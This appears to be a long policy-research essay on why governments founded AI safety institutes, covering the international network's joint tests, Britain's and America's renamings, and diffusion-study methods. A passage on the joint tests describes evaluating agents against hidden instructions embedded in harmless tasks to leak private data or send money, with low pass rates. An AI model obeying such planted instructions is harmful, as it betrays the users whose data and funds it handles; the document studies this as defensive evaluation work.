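### Kenya's seat without an institute

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the network's launch. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* notes that Kenya was the only African member. Kenya was still a member in 2026 and doesn't appear to have announced an institute. In September 2026, Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported that Kenya was working with countries including Britain and Australia on a declaration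 about AI safety. The report mentions child safety and the government's wish to be at the centre of global conversations about AI, but it doesn't mention an institute.

Kenya has done some of the network's work, although its membership also looks like an easy way to gain standing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits Kenya with writing ten fraud tasks and their tools for the July 2025 test. Kenyan researchers also analysed the results in Kiswahili. The tasks mentioned M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which the Hindi translators had to replace with an Indian equivalent. The paper calls the Kenyan team "Kenya AISI", using the common abbreviation for an AI safety institute, although Kenya had not founded one.

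### How closely announcements followed meetings

If governments set up institutes to win approval from other governments, their announcements might cluster around international meetings. Between 1 October 2023 and 30 June 2026 there were at least six summits or network meetings, in Bletchley, Seoul, San Francisco, Paris, San Diego and India. If an announcement counts as close to a meeting when it came within 30 days before or after the opening day, each meeting covers 61 days. These six periods don't overlap, so together they make up 366 of the 1,004 days, or about 36%.

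Ten national governments announced an institute in that time, including Britain. (The EU AI Office has no clear announcement date.) If they had chosen their dates at random, about 3.6 of the ten announcements would have been close to a meeting. Seven were:

- Britain, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, and the United States, on its first day;
- Singapore and South Korea, during the Seoul summit;
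- India and France, 11 and 10 days before the Paris summit;
- Australia, about a week before the San Diego meeting.

The announcements by Japan, Canada and Germany fell outside these periods. If the dates were independent, the binomial distribution gives about a 3% chance that seven or more of the ten announcements would fall within them.

But the dates are not independent, and three of the seven governments that made announcements close to a meeting were hosts. Britain announced its institute before its own summit, South Korea did so at its own, and France acted just before the one in Paris. Without these three, four of the remaining seven announcements were close to a meeting, compared with about 2.6 expected by chance. A result at least that high would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The count also depends on which meetings are included. Germany's decision, for instance, came about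 a month before a further network meeting in Seoul, and including that meeting could change the result.

Even if announcements of new institutes clustered strongly around summits, the pattern would show more about when governments announce institutes than about why they want them. A summit gives officials a deadline and ministers an audience, so a government that wants competent testers has as much reason to make its announcement there as one that wants praise.

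The approximate date of France's announcement was predictable from the summit calendar, without knowing the government's motives. France already had a joint evaluation centre, and in October 2024 CSIS suggested that France might name an official institute at its own summit in February. The government announced the institute ten days before the summit opened. Australia's date also has a domestic explanation, because its government had promised an AI plan by the end of the year.

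A researcher studying motives would have to look at what governments did between meetings. Internal papers showing that officials had designed the institute before they knew about the summit would be evidence against the idea that the government created it mainly to win approval, as would hiring that continued after the summit.

### The joint tests

The network's joint tests show some of what governments did between meetings. Members ran three by July 2025.

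| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and United Kingdom | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Subjects | General knowledge, invented facts and multilingual ability | Safeguards in ten languages, and cyberattacks | Agents' safety in nine languages, and cyberattacks |
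| Main lesson about method | Small differences in method can change the results | Human reviewers catch errors that automated graders make | Agents are harder to test, and to grade, than chatbots |

For the February 2025 test, members created 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. A language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages. However, the reviewers found grading errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which models may have less training data. A ministry that relied on automated grading could therefore have had more confidence in the safeguards in those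 languages than the evidence justified.

The July test was the largest of the three. It covered agents, AI systems that can plan and use tools such as email or a payment system. Nine members took part, but the United States did not. Agents attempted 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as creating a fake identity, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless but included a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored that instruction and didn't refuse the original task. A third group consisted of ambiguous or risky requests, and the agent passed if it finished without causing harm or asked for clarification.

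The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. Pass rates in some parts of the earlier conversation test had reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that a model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry one out when it has tools.

Performance also varied by language, though not in a consistent direction. When the South Korean team compared judgements of the same tasks in English and Korean, the agent had passed only in English in 50 cases and only in Korean in nine. In Farsi, both models seemed better than in English at resisting hidden instructions, a difference that an English-language test in London would not have found. The Canadian team thought this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi and often failed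 to use the tools. If so, they could become more dangerous in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

In the cybersecurity part, members tested two open models on puzzles that required breaking into practice systems. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task produced almost no extra successes, so other testers can save money by using the lower limit. Faults in the practice systems affected 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, so testers who didn't check for them could underestimate a model. Seah and colleagues' advice on randomness settings is less reliable, because their detailed analysis shows one model getting worse as randomness increased, but their closing recommendations attribute the decline to the other model.

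### Whether a seat in the network is useful

These tests support the argument that membership has practical value. Members get translated tasks, grading guides, shared software and help from native speakers, all of which would be expensive for one country to gather alone. The February 2025 test went faster because the cybersecurity testers agreed on their methods in advance and used Inspect, the British institute's software. A newcomer that takes part can learn how to design a test and where automated grading fails. A government that joins for recognition then also gets technical help, which gives even governments that mainly want the help a reason to seek recognition.

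Others have used the results too. The July test had exposed a weakness in how agents handle sensitive data, and the Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up test of this in routine work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, links to the report on the multilingual test in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

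However, the argument explains why governments join the network better than it explains why they found institutes. Australia and Kenya received these benefits without an institute. A permanent institute might make better use of them, because its staff can apply lessons from one test to the next. Australia relied on researchers from several organisations, who may not all be available next time. This is a good reason to have a standing team, but it could equally work in an existing science agency.

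CSIS warned before the first meeting that cooperation would take staff time and possibly money, and that members had not yet set clear goals. For a small institute, translating tasks and checking hundreds of answers could take time from work that its own government needs more. But members that joined only for standing would have had little reason to do this work, since few people outside the field would notice it. The number of members that did it suggests that their technical staff, at least, wanted the network to be useful.

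The network spreads norms about how to test as well as the norm of having an institute. Summit statements gave politicians a reason to want an institute, while in the joint tests specialists from different countries learned to grade the same answers with the same guide. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which members agree, including that evaluators should set clear objectives, report uncertainty and consider different languages. Later that year the members completed their first guide to good practice. DiMaggio and Powell described this kind of professional convergence, which can happen even if the institutes' names and structures differ.

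Members have been more willing to share methods than sensitive findings. Anyone could download the three models named in the first two tests. The July test included at least one model that wasn't available for anyone to download, but the published report doesn't name any models, so readers can't tell which products failed. Members may know more privately. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, partly because few suitable tests of agents existed.

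Members of the network still debate what evaluators should share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian paper that argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods but would withhold sensitive details, including datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, and techniques for defeating safeguards. Withholding such material is reasonable because publishing it could help attackers, and test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data.

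Members could still exchange this material in confidence, but the network's public documents don't oblige them to. Membership also doesn't give a government access to unreleased models, as the case of Mythos showed. A government that wants early access has to persuade the developer or reach a separate agreement with a country that already has it.

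## Competition, dependence and the renaming of the leading institutes

Early access to a frontier model usually depends on an American company, and sometimes on the American government. Other governments may therefore have founded institutes to compete for access and influence, or because a stronger country pushed them to. Britain and the United States changed their institutes in 2025. This helps to test both these explanations and imitation, because a government that was only copying a leader should have changed its institute too.

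### Competition for influence and investment

Britain was openly competing. Sunak had said that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and in May 2024 his government announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco. Donelan presented the office as part of a plan to set international standards on AI safety. It is poor evidence that Britain used the institute to attract companies, since it took British testers to California instead of bringing developers to Britain. It also had a practical use, because testers there could meet and recruit from the many leading developers nearby.

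Other governments, including Australia's and Japan's, also wanted influence over international rules. The American government is the most direct about this. NIST says its centre will help to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". (SI, or "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The centre's focus areas include tracking competition with China and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI, according to slides from March (NIST, 2026). In *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". These statements show how the Trump administration uses the centre, but not why the Biden administration founded it.

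There is less evidence that governments wanted to attract AI companies. In October 2024 the Indian government consulted Meta, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI about its planned institute, along with universities and digital-rights groups. It then moved the plan away from regulation and towards standards and identifying risks, which might reassure companies thinking of investing in India. But an institute probably matters much less to such companies than a country's engineers, electricity prices and taxes.

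If competition mattered, governments should have responded most to their own rivals. France announced its institute in January 2025, but Germany, which competes with France for AI investment, still had no plan for one that July and took 16 months to follow. German campaigners and industry groups pointed to rival countries to argue for an institute, so competition helped their case, but it doesn't explain when Germany acted. South Korea announced its institute five months after Japan, which looks more like a response to a rival, though South Korea was also hosting a summit at the time.

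Fear of being left out of rule-making is a more plausible motive than competition for investment. Countries that help write a technical standard can make it suit their own languages, laws and companies. Yet Australia and Kenya got seats in the international network without having an institute.

### Whether anyone required an institute

No state, lender or treaty appears to have required a government to found an AI safety institute. The Seoul statement did not require one, and Italy, which signed it, seems to have faced no penalty for never founding one. EU membership did not compel Germany or France to found theirs, since Italy and most other members have no institute.

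Most of the countries that adopted an AI safety institute are rich, while Kenya, probably the network member that relies most on foreign loans and aid, has none. Coercion should have made the most dependent countries the most likely to adopt, but the pattern is closer to the opposite.

The American government does put pressure on other countries, but over regulation. One of the tasks NIST lists for its centre is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments. A government that wanted to act on AI without provoking Washington might therefore prefer an institute without regulatory powers. But the centre received this task in June 2025, when only Australia and Germany had yet to announce their institutes, so the task can't explain the earlier ones.

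### Dependence on American developers

Dependence can shape an institute even if nobody makes a demand. When a company can refuse to share a model, a government that wants to test it has reason to become the kind of tester the company will accept. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many AI companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules for evaluations. Another government with its own procedures might have struggled to persuade those companies to go through another set of tests. DiMaggio and Powell would expect institutes in this situation to become more alike, since they all rely on the same few developers.

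Dependence explains the form of the institutes better than it explains why governments decided to have them. It gives governments a reason to leave regulatory powers out of an institute's remit and to use familiar testing methods. Germany is a partial exception, because its lack of access to Mythos was a reason to want an institute. But neither Anthropic nor the American government seems to have asked Germany to found one.

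American politics can also affect the terms of access. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the American centre's latest testing agreements build on earlier ones that the parties had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives. If the American government can change the terms for its own testers, it may also be able to influence what American companies share abroad. Foreign institutes could do little to prevent this, but developers would have more reason to keep working with institutes whose tests they found useful.

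### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. This was three days after the AI summit in Paris, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* points out. Britain and the United States had refused to sign the summit's final statement, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said governments should put policies for growth ahead of safety.

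In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle told Parliament the same day that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", and Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

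Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted the change differently, suggesting that Britain was following the United States towards innovation with little regulation. It also reported that the institute would drop its work on bias and free speech.

Kyle was mostly right about continuity. Three of the four areas in the institute's founding paper (dangerous abilities, safeguards and loss of control) fit easily under "security". The fourth was effects on society, including bias and persuasion, so security had not always been the team's only priority. The institute continued some of this work and went on to publish large experiments on persuasion.

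Some of the institute's work did change. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced a new criminal misuse team at the institute, working with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Ministers could appear both serious about security and welcoming to developers by announcing the new name and the Anthropic agreement together. Competition for investment may therefore explain the renaming better than it explains the institute's founding.

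### Two new names in Washington

The United States went further in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

The centre kept much of its technical work. NIST says the centre's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses AI systems from rival countries, including whether they contain backdoors. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the focus on evaluations and security vulnerabilities but was concerned about whether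 lawmakers would give the centre enough resources and authority.

The centre changed its name again in October 2026. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but has not explained why. The most likely reason is an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's view that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

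Other official pages changed at about the same time. NIST last edited *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI, the day after the order. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page that NASA updated in November 2026, attributes the agency's new wording to the order.

The order accounts for only part of the centre's new name. Simply replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" would have produced the "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation". Officials also added "Advancing" and put innovation before standards, perhaps to keep the abbreviation close to the old one.

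The centre continued to work on evaluations under its new name. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The public can comment until February 2027. To measure uplift, testers might compare how well people plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. NIST says the centre also published practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation.

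A change in who runs the centre may matter more than its name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior officials to report to the director of the White House science office and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both directors to help manage the centre. If they take more control, they could change which models the centre tests or which results it publishes.

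### Whether the United States left the joint work

The United States worked less with other institutes in 2025 but stayed in the network. The Trump administration cancelled plans for institute staff to attend the Paris summit, and the United States was the only one of the network's ten members to miss the joint test in July. It was still a member when the network changed its name in December.

The United States' role in the network had shrunk, and Britain was now the coordinator. NIST's current description of the centre's international work covers foreign regulation and standards but not the network. American cooperation with Britain continued in 2026. The United States therefore seems to have put less effort into the network while keeping a partner it found useful.

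### How the followers responded

None of the other institutes appears to have closed or dropped "safety" from its name after Britain and the United States did.

| Institute | Name after the leaders' changes | Known changes in its work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Kept "safety" | Plans for more staff and stronger testing of cyber abilities |
| Singapore | Kept "safety" | More testing of agents |
| Canada | Apparently kept "safety" | Unclear |
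| South Korea | Apparently kept "safety" | Unclear |
| India | Apparently kept "safety" | Setting-up continued through 2025 |
| France | Kept "sécurité" | Unclear |
| European Union | Never had "safety" in the AI Office's name | Still a regulator with a safety unit |
| Australia | Chose "safety" in November 2025 | New institute |
| Germany | Chose both "safety" and "security" in 2026 | New institute with an early focus on cybersecurity |

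France announced its institute two weeks before Kyle's speech, so it was not copying Britain's new name. The word "sécurité" in the French name can mean either safety or security.

Australia is the best evidence against pure imitation, because it chose "safety" for its institute's name nine months after Britain had dropped the word and five months after the United States had. Ministers who only wanted their institute to look like the most prestigious ones could have copied either of the newer names. But the two leaders had chosen different names, so an imitator would have had to decide which to follow. A government might also imitate its peers as a group, and most of them still used "safety".

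### Why "safety" survived

The follower countries may have acted for their own reasons. After the renaming, Japan, for example, still compared its institute's size with Britain's, but it didn't copy the new name, and its plans dealt with practical gaps in testing. This explanation is harder to check for Canada and South Korea because it isn't clear whether their institutes' work changed.

Governments may also have found it easier to leave existing institutes alone. Renaming one means rewriting documents and explaining the change to foreign colleagues, while closing one means losing specialists and perhaps admitting a mistake. That could explain why the older institutes kept their names, but not why Australia chose "safety" for a new one. The American government also renamed its centre twice in about 16 months, so renaming can't be very difficult. Closing an institute is harder, so an institute's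 survival is weak evidence that its government values its work.

The network may also have helped preserve the original idea of an AI safety institute. It still had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name when Australia announced its institute, and Australian ministers cited the Seoul summit to justify the decision. However, if the network's name had been the main reason for keeping "safety", some members might have dropped the word after the network changed its name in December 2025. None seems to have done so in the following year, and Germany, which was not one of the network's ten members, included "safety" in its institute's name in 2026.

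Different explanations can apply to different governments. The network's influence fits Australia best, while Japan seems to have had its own practical reasons. An institute that has changed little may have kept its name because nobody saw a need to replace it.

Some followers, notably Japan and Germany, gave more attention to security but used "safety" in their institutes' names. A government interested only in resembling Britain would more likely have copied the new name and left its institute's work unchanged. But neither country was necessarily following Britain, because both could see for themselves that AI models were getting better at hacking.

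## How far the evidence can separate function from legitimacy

Governments may have founded similar institutes without copying each other, just as Japan and Germany may have turned to cybersecurity independently of Britain. Francis Galton raised a version of this problem in 1889, when he objected that the societies whose customs Edward Tylor had compared at an anthropology conference might have taken a custom from a single source. Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, explains that the comparison would then contain only one independent observation. Researchers call this Galton's problem. Ten institutes modelled on Britain's would likewise count as one independent observation. But a researcher who assumes copying can wrongly credit Britain with decisions that other governments would have made anyway.

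*Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, citing Elkins and Simmons, separates three sources of clustered decisions: similar responses to similar conditions, diffusion, and coordinated action. The spread of the institutes probably involved all three.

### The event-history model

Statistical studies of diffusion usually estimate together the effects of a government's own circumstances and its peers' choices. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, trace this use of event-history analysis to Berry and Berry's 1990 study of American state lotteries. Earlier researchers had rarely examined both influences at once. Berry and Berry found that electoral politics, poor public finances and lotteries in neighbouring states all helped to predict when a state would start a lottery.

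The data take the same form as in Shipan and Volden's study of smoking laws, with one row per government per period. A simple version of the model for institutes would be:

$$\ln\frac{h_{it}}{1-h_{it}} = \alpha_t + \beta x_{it} + \rho \sum_j w_{ij}\,y_{j,t-1}$$

- $h_{it}$ is the probability that country $i$ adopts in period $t$, given that it has not done so already. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption.
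- $\alpha_t$ is the baseline for the period, which is the same for every country.
- $x_{it}$ is a trait of the country, such as income, and $\beta$ is the effect of that trait. Each further trait needs its own $\beta$.
- $y_{j,t-1}$ is 1 if country $j$ had adopted by the end of the previous period and 0 if it had not.
- $w_{ij}$ is the weight of country $j$ as a peer of country $i$. The weights for each country add up to 1.
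- $\rho$ is the effect of peers' adoptions.

When Mallinson and Jansa re-estimated the lottery model, the coefficient for neighbouring states settled at around 3. A state with lotteries in half its neighbours would have odds of adoption about 4.5 times those of a similar state with none, because $e^{3 \times 0.5}$ is about 4.5.

The result depends heavily on who counts as a peer. Just before Germany decided to found an institute, eight of the nine other countries that signed the Seoul Statement of Intent had announced one. If those nine are Germany's peers, the peer term is 0.89. If they are the nine countries on its borders, of which only France had clearly founded an institute, the term is 0.11. With a coefficient of 3, peers would multiply Germany's odds of adoption by about 14 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

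Gilardi advises researchers to choose weights that fit a particular mechanism. Commuter flows between Swiss cantons, for example, measure tax competition better than a shared border does. Ticino and Valais are neighbours, but the only link between them is a mountain road that is closed for much of the year. For AI safety institutes, a measure of learning would need comparable results from several countries, and in the early years hardly any such results existed outside Britain.

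Giving every country equal weight would avoid the choice, but the peer term would then be the same for all governments that had not yet adopted. It would also rise over time, as the capabilities of AI models have, so the regression could not separate copying from a shared shock.

### Why ten adoptions are too few

A common rule of thumb for regressions of this kind is to have at least ten events, here adoptions, for each parameter. Ten governments followed Britain, which is enough for one parameter. A model with three national traits, a time trend and a separate peer term for each of the four mechanisms of diffusion has eight parameters and would require 80 adoptions. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously*, discuss seven mechanisms, and including a peer term for each would raise the requirement to 110 adoptions, more than half the number of United Nations member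 states.

Dividing time into shorter periods would not help. Monthly data on 193 countries from November 2023 to June 2026 would have about 6,000 rows but the same number of adoptions.

The rule of ten events per parameter is only a rough guide, because simulations have found that fewer are sometimes enough and that ten are sometimes too few. The number needed depends on how strong the effects are, how rare adoption is and how closely the explanatory variables are correlated. Correlation is a particular problem in studying institutes, because the rich countries with large AI research sectors also tend to be close partners of Britain and the United States. Methods that pull extreme estimates towards zero can produce stable results from a small sample, but those results depend more on the researcher's assumptions.

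A small sample can also make the calculation fail. Every national government known to have founded an institute after the Seoul summit had agreed to the ministerial statement there. If no other government has founded one since the summit, the estimated effect of agreeing to the statement is infinite.

Mallinson and Jansa tested how much results change as adoptions accumulate. They took 83 policies that at least 42 American states had adopted, fitted a model to the early adoptions, and refitted it each time more states adopted. The coefficient for neighbouring states changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted, and occasionally switched from positive to negative. Results sometimes remained unstable in larger samples. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the effect of neighbours became statistically significant, lost significance, and regained it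 between 30 and 48 adoptions.

Mallinson had the same experience with medical marijuana laws. In an early study, Mallinson and a co-author found that these laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they added later adoptions. One possible reason is that the first governments to adopt a policy have different motives from those that wait until it is normal. Mallinson and Jansa set no minimum number of adoptions for a study, and they think early studies are worthwhile if researchers draw conclusions only about early adopters. As peer reviewers, they have seen studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions, so a regression on AI safety institutes would have precedents, though its results would probably change as more governments founded institutes.

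### Convergence in other AI policies

Researchers can get larger samples by studying AI policies that more governments have adopted. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries for AI strategies and coded the goals, approaches and principles of 74 national strategies available in English, along with three regional ones. Of the 74 national strategies, 71 support AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation.

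These figures are better evidence of similarity than of convergence, which means moving closer together from different starting points. If nearly every strategy supports research, whatever its date, the strategies were already similar in that respect from the start. The yearly counts also reflect how many strategies governments published, which rose from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that this can distort the trends, and that the causes of convergence remain underexplored. For institutes, their results are mainly a reason not to read too much into stated aims. A promise of research and ethical AI in a founding document is little evidence that a government copied the British institute.

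Dates allow a stricter test. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared public registers of the AI systems that governments use, which hold 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They checked which of 23 fields, or kinds of information, each register asked for. To measure how similar two registers were, they divided the number of fields the registers shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Registers with 10 and 12 fields, eight of them shared, would score 8/14, or 0.57.

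If governments copied recent examples, registers that started at about the same time should be more alike. Pairs that started within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the rest. When Das and Guha shuffled the dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the 120 pairs came from only 16 registers and repositories, so the test could have missed a modest amount of copying.

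Das and Guha also point out that similarity would not prove borrowing, since officials with the same administrative problem may choose the same obvious fields. Better evidence would be a borrowed template, technical assistance or a record of how officials chose the design. Britain's help to other institutes is evidence of this kind, but it shows only that governments borrowed methods, not why they wanted an institute.

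Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary to govern different things. They analysed official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appeared near "safety", within a moving 15-word window, more often than chance would predict. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones, which use a single word for both safety and security.

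The American result is fragile because "robustness" probably appears only once in the American texts. The table of results counts 15 windows for the word, and a single occurrence falls within 15 successive windows. The three collections also contain different kinds of document, including a European law and an American executive order, which could explain some of the differences. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that practice may differ from the texts. Their general warning still applies to institutes, because two governments can each found an "AI safety institute" and give the two institutes different work.

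Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, come closest to studying the institutes directly. They studied jurisdictions that have some influence over AI but no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. They looked for rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six were binding. Eleven jurisdictions had an evaluation body, but only the EU's could act on its findings.

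Governments seeking standing might well agree on the form of AI governance and give it little legal force. But governments also had practical reasons to leave out enforcement powers, so this finding fits both explanations. Legal form can also be misleading. A Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". The study records formal powers but not staff, budgets or technical ability. It also excludes documents on defence and national security, which may matter for an institute like Germany's, since a security council decided to found it.

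### What a small number of cases can show

With only ten cases, a researcher can study each one closely and look for evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of finding a costed testing plan that predates the announcement is 60% if the government wanted the institute for its work and 20% if it wanted the institute for the standing it would bring. Starting from even odds, finding such a plan would raise the probability that the government wanted the work to 75%. A speech about protecting the public might be 95% likely in the first case and 90% in the second, so it would raise the probability only to about 51%. Ministers' speeches are weak evidence because they are likely under either explanation.

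Document tracing, which political scientists usually call process tracing, follows a decision from the first proposal to the final budget. Gilardi cites Kurt Weyland's research on pension reform in Bolivia, where a crucial event was a budget director attending a speech by the architect of Chile's private pensions. That contact shows where an idea came from, but how closely officials studied the foreign policy is better evidence of their motives. In Katja Biedenkopf's research on the influence of EU environmental law, many of the people involved in Washington State knew the legislation well, which suggests learning. Californian policymakers wanted to lead other states by following the EU's example but paid less attention to the details, which suggests imitation. For an AI institute, researchers could similarly check whether officials had read the British evaluations or only the announcements.

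Comparing texts can establish copying almost beyond doubt. Gilardi describes a Venezuelan tax law that referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Its drafters had copied Mexico's blacklist of countries so literally that they included Venezuela.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the other institutes' founding documents with the British founding paper. A researcher could search for long runs of shared words, after removing phrases that both texts could have taken from a summit statement. This is harder across languages, because translators may use standard English phrases that make two texts look more alike than the originals. Copied wording also shows that an institute borrowed, but not why. An official in a hurry might paste in a British mission statement and then write a careful testing plan, so which passages match matters more than how many.

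Governments without an institute provide a comparison group. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, the nine jurisdictions with no evaluation body are Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. This list is provisional because the researchers recorded only bodies named in their documents, and Kore and Dhawan include Brazil and Israel among the later adopters. Schwab and colleagues also count a Swiss institute, although Switzerland does not belong to the international network. With so few cases, reclassifying one country could change the result.

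The most useful non-adopter may be Italy, which is outside that sample. Like Germany, it belongs to the EU and the G7, signed the Seoul statement and faced the arrival of Mythos. If Italian agencies already test frontier models, Italy had less need for an institute, which would fit the function explanation. If Italy has no such testers and its officials see no need for them, the shared threat cannot by itself explain Germany's decision. The two countries also differ in other ways. Gilardi warns that cases never match perfectly, and recommends choosing varied cases and tracing the decisions within each.

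| Method | Evidence for function | Evidence against function | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Officials estimated the testing work and compared ways to do it before the announcement | Officials chose the name and launch date first and looked for tasks afterwards | Briefings for ministers, budget requests, options papers and correspondence with British officials |
| Text comparison | Testing methods match the British ones, with changes for local needs | Only the name, mission and claims to leadership match | Dated drafts in the original languages, British documents and summit statements |
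| Comparison with non-adopters | Governments that lacked testers founded institutes, while similar ones that already had testers did not | Ties to earlier adopters predict which governments founded institutes, but the need for testers does not | Lists of existing testing teams, access agreements with developers and rejected proposals |

Many of these records may stay closed for years, especially those about national security or private agreements with developers. Budget requests are probably the easiest to obtain, because parliaments and auditors examine public spending. They could show whether a ministry had worked out what its institute would do before asking for money.

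## Why copied agencies often lack the capacity of the original

The motive for founding an agency affects its capacity, meaning its ability to test frontier models competently and inform decisions, only if it changes how people run the agency afterwards. A ministry that asked for money before working out what its institute would do could still end up with a good one. Sociologists and international development researchers have described how the founding motive can change the way an agency is run. A simpler problem is that a government that sincerely wants the work done can still copy badly.

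### Structure without the work

By the 1970s, researchers had repeatedly found that people in organisations break the written rules and fail to carry out decisions. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations still kept adding departments, programmes and procedures. They argued that an organisation needs outside support as well as results, and gains that support by having whatever people expect a proper organisation to have. They call these expectations myths because people accept them without checking, whether or not they are true. For example, a company puts up No Smoking signs because it would look negligent without them, even if nobody enforces the rule.

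Meeting outsiders' expectations can make an organisation less effective. A university that hires a Nobel prizewinner gains prestige and perhaps research grants, but gets less teaching for its money. The organisation could defy those expectations, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't suit its work, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan think each option puts its support at risk. They argue that organisations more often decouple their formal structure from their daily work. Managers leave professionals alone, keep goals vague and collect little information about results. A hospital can then report how many patients it treated instead of how many it cured.

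Decoupling lasts because few people want to inspect the work. Staff and funders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and an inspection would call that assumption into question. Meyer and Rowan therefore predict that organisations built around outside expectations will minimise inspection and evaluation. They add that boards and government agencies often accept this because trusting credentials is easier than checking the work.

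An AI safety institute could similarly have a director, a mission and a seat at every international meeting without anyone asking whether its tests found anything the developer had missed. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research units, and less where customers can inspect the product. Testing frontier models is more like the work of a research unit. If an institute finds no dangerous abilities in a model, the model may be safe or the testing may be poor, and a minister reading the report can't easily tell which.

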